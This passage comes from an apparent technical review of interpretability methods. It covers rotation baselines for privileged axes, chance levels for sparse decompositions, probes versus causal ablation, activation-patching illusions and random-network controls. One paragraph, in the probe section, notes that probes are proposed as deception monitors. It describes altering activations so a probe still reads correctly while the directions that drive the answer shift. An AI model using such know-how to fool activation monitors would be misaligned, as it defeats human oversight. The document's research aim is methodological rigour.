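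| Coordinates carry meaning | Scores before and after rotation, with outlier dimensions removed | Shared variation that almost any axis picks up |
| Activity is low-dimensional | Varied text, new prompts, and no first token | A prompt template, a small sample, or one enormous vector |
| A set of directions holds a notable share of the activity | A rotated copy of the set, and random directions with the same covariance as the activations | The freedom to pick the best matches from a long list |
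| Directions have a special function | Changes of equal size along other directions, including some selected in the same way for another purpose | Damage from the size of the change, or an effect guaranteed by the selection |
| Training created the structure | An untrained network with the same architecture | Properties of the text, the architecture or the method |
| The structure is universal | Models trained from independent seeds, compared on new data with and without a fitted rotation | An accident of one training run |

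One experiment rarely covers more than two of these rows. For example, a rotation test can show that coordinates are unusual, but not whether the model uses them.

### Independent seeds and random rotations

To test whether a structure is universal, researchers need models trained from different random seeds, and the answer can depend on whether they allow a rotation between the models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 coordinates, and several copies of a tiny transformer trained on nested brackets. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy's residual stream reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant vector would. McCann then used a single batch of activations to fit a rotation between the two copies. With that rotation applied, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the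 Pythia models, nearly as much as in the model it was trained on.

The copies evidently arrange their activations in much the same way but in different coordinates, as the rotation argument predicts. McCann also concludes that the rotation between two copies is essentially uniformly random. This seems to contradict de Varda and colleagues' finding that original axes match other models slightly better than rotated axes do.

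The two results are compatible, because McCann's tests are too blunt to detect a small preference for the axes. One test measures how far the fitted rotation R is from the identity matrix I, which leaves every coordinate where it is:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace, tr(R), is the sum of R's diagonal entries, so it depends only on how well each coordinate in one copy lines up with the same-numbered coordinate in the other. There is no reason to expect them to line up. If the second copy had exactly the same coordinates in a randomly shuffled order, the trace would average 1 and the distance would be about 31.97. McCann's measured distance is within 0.1 percent of √(2 × 512) = 32, the prediction for a random rotation. The shuffled copy's distance would also be that close, so this test could not distinguish it from a randomly rotated copy.

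The other test compared R's eigenvalues with those of a random rotation and showed no difference (p ≈ 1). But the eigenvalues of a random shuffle also lie almost evenly around a circle, so this test is not very sensitive to shared axes either. De Varda and colleagues let each coordinate match any other, so they could detect a weak correspondence. The kurtosis of R's individual entries would test McCann's conclusion better, because it is about 3 for a random rotation and 512 for a pure shuffle.

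McCann's study also gives reason to doubt a common measure of universality, in which researchers train one autoencoder per model and check whether the feature directions match. By this measure, 98 percent of features had a partner in the other copy with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and in Pythia the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93, yet the autoencoder failed on the other copy's activations. These similarities are much higher than a random rotation should produce, since it would make a feature and its counterpart nearly perpendicular. Even the best match among tens of thousands of random directions in 512 dimensions would only reach about 0.2. Something other than shared features probably produced the matches. Both autoencoders may have started from the same random values, and many of their directions may have barely moved during training.

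### What random directions explain by chance

Sparse decompositions need their own control because they select the best directions from a long list. Suppose we approximate a random 4,096-dimensional vector with 25 directions from a list of 150,000, about the number of tokens in a large vocabulary. If the list is random, we can calculate how much of the vector's squared length the 25 will explain.

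1. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which here is 1/64. One direction therefore explains 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, or 0.024 percent.
2. The best 25 of 150,000 are the top 0.0167 percent. For a Gaussian, that means values more than about 3.59 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Beyond a cutoff t, the average squared value of a standard Gaussian is 1 + tφ(t)/Q(t), where φ is the Gaussian density and Q is the probability of exceeding t. At 3.59 this is about 14.8.
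4. Each chosen direction therefore explains about 14.8/4,096 of the squared length, or 0.36 percent, and 25 of them explain about 9 percent.

The chosen directions are all slightly aligned with the target, so they overlap a little. Fitting them jointly explains closer to 8 percent. The table shows the simple sums for other numbers of directions.

| Directions used | Fixed in advance | Best of 150,000 |
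|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 16% |

Selecting the best 25 directions from a list multiplies the chance level by about 15. A longer list makes little difference, since the best 25 of 1.5 million directions would explain about 12 percent. The number of dimensions matters much more, because halving it doubles the simple sum.

A report that 25 directions explain 10 percent of an activation is therefore unremarkable in a stream of this width. With 16 directions, Gurnee and colleagues assigned a 6 to 7 percent share of concept vectors to the J-space, but outsiders will find that share hard to judge because the width of Claude's residual stream isn't public. When they estimated how many vectors were active, they compared their set with an equally large random one, which was the right kind of control.

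Even a uniformly random list of directions can be too weak a baseline. The calculation assumes that the target could point anywhere, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the target and the 150,000 directions all lay within the same 1,024 dimensions of the stream, the best 25 would explain roughly a quarter of the target by chance. A list that merely shared the activations' covariance would then explain far more of the target than a uniformly random one. A rotated copy of the tested set doesn't solve this problem, because rotation preserves the angles within the set but not the set's relation to the activations. Showing that the particular directions matter requires a control list that matches the activations' covariance.

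### Decoding a quantity is not the same as using it

A linear probe can show that an activation contains information, but later layers may never read it from the direction the probe found. Suppose a residual stream stores a date exactly in its first coordinate and less precisely in its second, and later layers read only the second. A probe trained to predict the date will use the first coordinate, but deleting that coordinate will not change the model's answers.

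Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, tested this with questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe for the day of the year reached an R² of 0.996 at its best and 0.981 at the layer where the researchers intervened. Ablating the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as ablating random directions did.

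The researchers also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by training it on the effects of interventions, to search for directions whose removal damaged the answers. Ablating the resulting four-dimensional subspace at the same layer reduced accuracy from 42 percent to zero. The angle between the two subspaces was about 88 degrees, which is what one would expect from two random subspaces in a 2,304-dimensional stream.

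The two searches can find different directions because they depend on different quantities. If Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the date, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹c, which depends only on how the activations vary. The directions whose removal changes the output most depend on the gradient of the output, which comes from the weights of later layers.

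If the model stores the date several times, removing one copy could be harmless. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried LEACE, which erases everything a linear probe can read about a chosen target, and it caused no loss either. The model may still have used traces that the target didn't cover, such as a separate direction for each month, but the results are good evidence that it didn't need the direction the probe had found.

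The evidence that the DAS subspace computes durations is weaker. The subspace held about 26 times as much of the activation's squared length as a random four-dimensional subspace would, so removing it moved the activation about five times as far as the random control did. Removing it also raised the model's loss by 69 nats. Uniform guessing from a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens gives a loss of 12.5 nats per token, so even for a three-digit answer, the ablated model did far worse than uniform guessing. Zeroing a subspace removes its constant part as well as its information, and removing a constant can be very destructive, as it was for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Replacing the activation's component in the subspace with its average value would keep the constant part and remove only the information.

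Fadnavis and colleagues found that ablating the subspace reduced accuracy on duration questions by 12.6 times the average reduction on 240 prompts about other things, which general damage can't easily explain. But at that layer, the autoencoder features closest to the subspace responded to forms of the verb "to be", which the researchers describe as part of the wording of a duration question. The ablation may therefore have impaired the model's ability to identify the question rather than its ability to count days.

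The study also shows why angles are a poor way to report overlap. Two random four-dimensional subspaces in this stream have an expected angle of 87.6 degrees, and the researchers found an angle of 85.3 degrees between the DAS subspace and one calculated from the gradient. The squared cosine, which measures the overlap, is almost four times the chance level, even though the angles differ by only 2.3 degrees. Guda's angles of 84 to 87 degrees are difficult to interpret for the same reason, and a ratio to chance would be much easier to read.

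The gap between decoding and use matters in practice because some researchers propose probes as monitors for deception or other unwanted behaviour. Fadnavis and colleagues altered activations so that the DAS subspace shifted by the equivalent of 71 days while the probe's error stayed at 5.7 days. This shows that a probe can read the date accurately despite a large change in directions that affect the answer. They designed the change to keep the probe's reading correct, so the result doesn't show how often a probe would fail without such a deliberate change.

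### When an intervention opens its own pathway

Interventions can mislead in the opposite way, by giving a direction an influence it doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this for activation patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Activation patching copies part of an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs its input x. It stores x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x) and computes the output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

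The inputs 1 and 5 give the hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We can then patch the first run along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0).

1. The two vectors have components of 0.71 and 3.54 along this direction, a difference of 2.83.
2. Adding 2.83 times the direction to the first vector changes it by (2, 2, 0), to (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had patched the third unit.

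The patch works even though it does not change the unit that carries the signal. The first unit differs between the inputs but is not read, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary. The researchers used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the names, then patched them between prompts with opposite orders. The middle column shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

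| Patched part of layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

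Patching the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within the layer weakened it substantially. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. In the equivalent test, the residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect.

Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this illusion. An MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output, and a search can exploit variation along them. The residual stream has no such unused dimensions, since every later layer reads from it. But it could still contain a dormant direction that a large push could activate.

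### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about distributed representations, and that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores.

They also argue that the test can reject a direction that does carry the signal. In the small network, the output weights read only part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector changes the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction seems to fail the test, but this happens because the vector is shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes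 the illusion, because the patched activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5.

The rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so it doesn't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their example is artificial. After a rotation of the hidden layer, the illusory direction has the role of the third unit, and the other two axes become a disconnected and a dormant one. They reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP's hidden layer with the residual stream, which are separate components.

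Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider a search to have failed if the direction it finds changes 4 percent of answers, and they show that the other measure can exaggerate small effects. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about half, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so three shifts of this size could together change the answer.

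In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on. A direction that also worked for new facts would be better evidence of something the model uses in general.

Both groups found a direction for name order in the residual stream after layer 8, and Wu and colleagues' version changed the answer in about 70 percent of trials. They disagree mainly about what to call a direction that can control the output but normally doesn't. The distinction matters for a claim of privilege because the claim concerns the model's ordinary computation. It therefore helps to use both patching with values from real inputs, which tests whether a direction can carry the information, and ablation, which tests whether the model needs it. Both tests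 should keep the activation within its usual range and use prompts that played no part in finding the direction.

### What an untrained network can reveal

A method may also find structure unrelated to what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The resulting features received automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers.

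A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector, and its layers tend to keep similar inputs similar, so much of the structure of the text survives in the activations. An autoencoder can learn a feature that responds to "October", and a language model asked to explain the feature will do so correctly, even though the explanation describes a pattern in the text that reached the activations without any training of the transformer.

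Probes have the same weakness. Fadnavis and colleagues' probe for dates reached an R² of 0.956 in Pythia-1.4B before training, when the model could not answer any questions. A high R² in the trained model is therefore poor evidence that training produced a representation of the calendar. By contrast, the damage from ablating the DAS subspace appeared only as the model learned.

Similar failures occurred earlier in computer vision. Makelov and colleagues recall that Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures.

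The random-network result is evidence against the scores, but not against every feature they rate highly. A trained model may well use its direction for "October" even if an untrained model has a similar one. The score can't establish that, so researchers need a measure on which the trained network clearly does better. De Varda and colleagues' test meets this standard, because the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later extended the idea from random models to random versions of the method, comparing autoencoders with random baselines. This comparison addresses a separate problem, because an autoencoder could score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one and still do no better than arbitrary directions in the trained network.

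### Who has to prove what?

One side in the debate assumes by default that residual stream coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues write that theory suggests individual coordinates "should have no special significance". On this view, anyone who claims a coordinate is special must first show that a random direction would not do as well. This default is convenient because the rotated activations provide an exact baseline, and it guards against reading meaning into a coordinate just because it looks interesting.

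Others point out that the symmetry belongs to the architecture, and that ordinary training breaks it. Elhage and colleagues found that the default assumption of no privileged basis is false in practice, and later experiments with Adam largely explain why. If training with Adam almost always favours the axes to some extent, we learn little by rejecting the default. The useful questions are how strong the preference is and whether it matters.

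Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different stages of the argument. Tests of coordinates should start with the rotation baseline, but with enough data they can reject it over a trivial difference. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis of a randomly oriented vector has an expected value of 2.995 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. For the mean over 131,072 independent vectors, the standard error is only about 0.0004. A mean kurtosis of 3.01 would be nearly 40 standard errors too high, although nobody would learn anything useful from such a model's coordinates.

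The size of the effect should therefore matter more than its p-value. De Varda and colleagues' term "partially canonical" conveys that size because it places the original axes between random ones and the best rotation. Calling the axes privileged without qualification would suggest a much larger effect.

A claim that coordinates are arbitrary also needs evidence. Failing to find a preference is informative only if the test could have detected one, and this is the problem with McCann's conclusion about random rotations. De Varda and colleagues explain why the answer affects ordinary research. If the axes were fully arbitrary, studying single coordinates would reveal no more than studying random directions. But if some axes are privileged, common measures of similarity between models miss real structure, because those measures are designed to be unaffected by rotation.

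For functional directions, rotation symmetry provides no such default. Every trained model responds more strongly to some directions than to others, and rotating the whole model moves those directions but preserves the stronger response. Showing that a chosen set beats random directions is therefore weak evidence. The researcher should show that it also beats the strongest alternative, such as directions that affect the output equally strongly but have no connection to the proposed role. Most of the J-space experiments lack that comparison. The perturbation test, which removes the advantage of sensitive directions, did not distinguish J-lens vectors from other directions.

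### Guda's requirements

Guda informally proposes that privileged geometry should at least be statistically distinct from the rest of the residual stream. Guda argues that the ordering around the predicted token goes further, because a direction's place in it predicts other geometric properties and also the timing and kind of change that an intervention causes. Guda also cites consistency across models. The geometric pattern appeared in all 18, although only the ten instruction-tuned models were tested for the timing and kind of change.

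The minimum, statistical distinctness, is too weak on its own because a search for high-variance directions will find some even in noise. Suppose 224 prompts, the number in Guda's set of short questions, produced random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction. Random-matrix theory predicts that the first principal component would appear to have about (1 + √(4,096/224))² ≈ 28 times the average variance. It would look distinct, but on new prompts its variance would fall back to the average. Statistical distinctness should count only if it holds on data not used to choose the directions.

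A better requirement is that the directions predict other geometric properties. Guda compared the ordering anchored to the predicted token with ordinary PCA, and the anchored ordering gave a steeper gradient of local clustering in all 30 combinations of model and prompt set. The result barely changed when Guda used the same number of control dimensions in every model, so differences in that number don't explain it. But the control differs from the main method in more than one way, so the evidence supports the ordering more than the use of the predicted token as its anchor.

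The requirement about interventions is the most valuable of the four, provided that the interventions are equal in size, which Guda's were not. The results also varied more than the averages suggest. In GPT-OSS 120B, scrambling the second group of directions, S, changed the first token in 36.2 percent of outputs, compared with 28.8 percent for the leading group, D, the reverse of the usual order. All these behavioural tests used a single depth.

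A result that is consistent across models still needs a control, because a flaw in the method would also recur in every model. The base models in Guda's study show that instruction tuning did not create the ordering. Showing that training created it would require testing untrained models, which would take little compute.

A good set of requirements should also exclude directions that nobody would call privileged. Guda's criteria would probably admit the leading principal components of any varied set of prompts. These components are statistically distinct by construction, reproduce most of the clustering gradient on the short questions, and would probably change the output sooner than random directions if scrambled. The same would be true in nearly any model. If these components qualify, "privileged" means little more than "high in variance". To exclude them, the criteria would also have to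 require that the directions outperform others with the same variance under changes of the same size, and that at least one of their effects not follow from how the researcher selected them.
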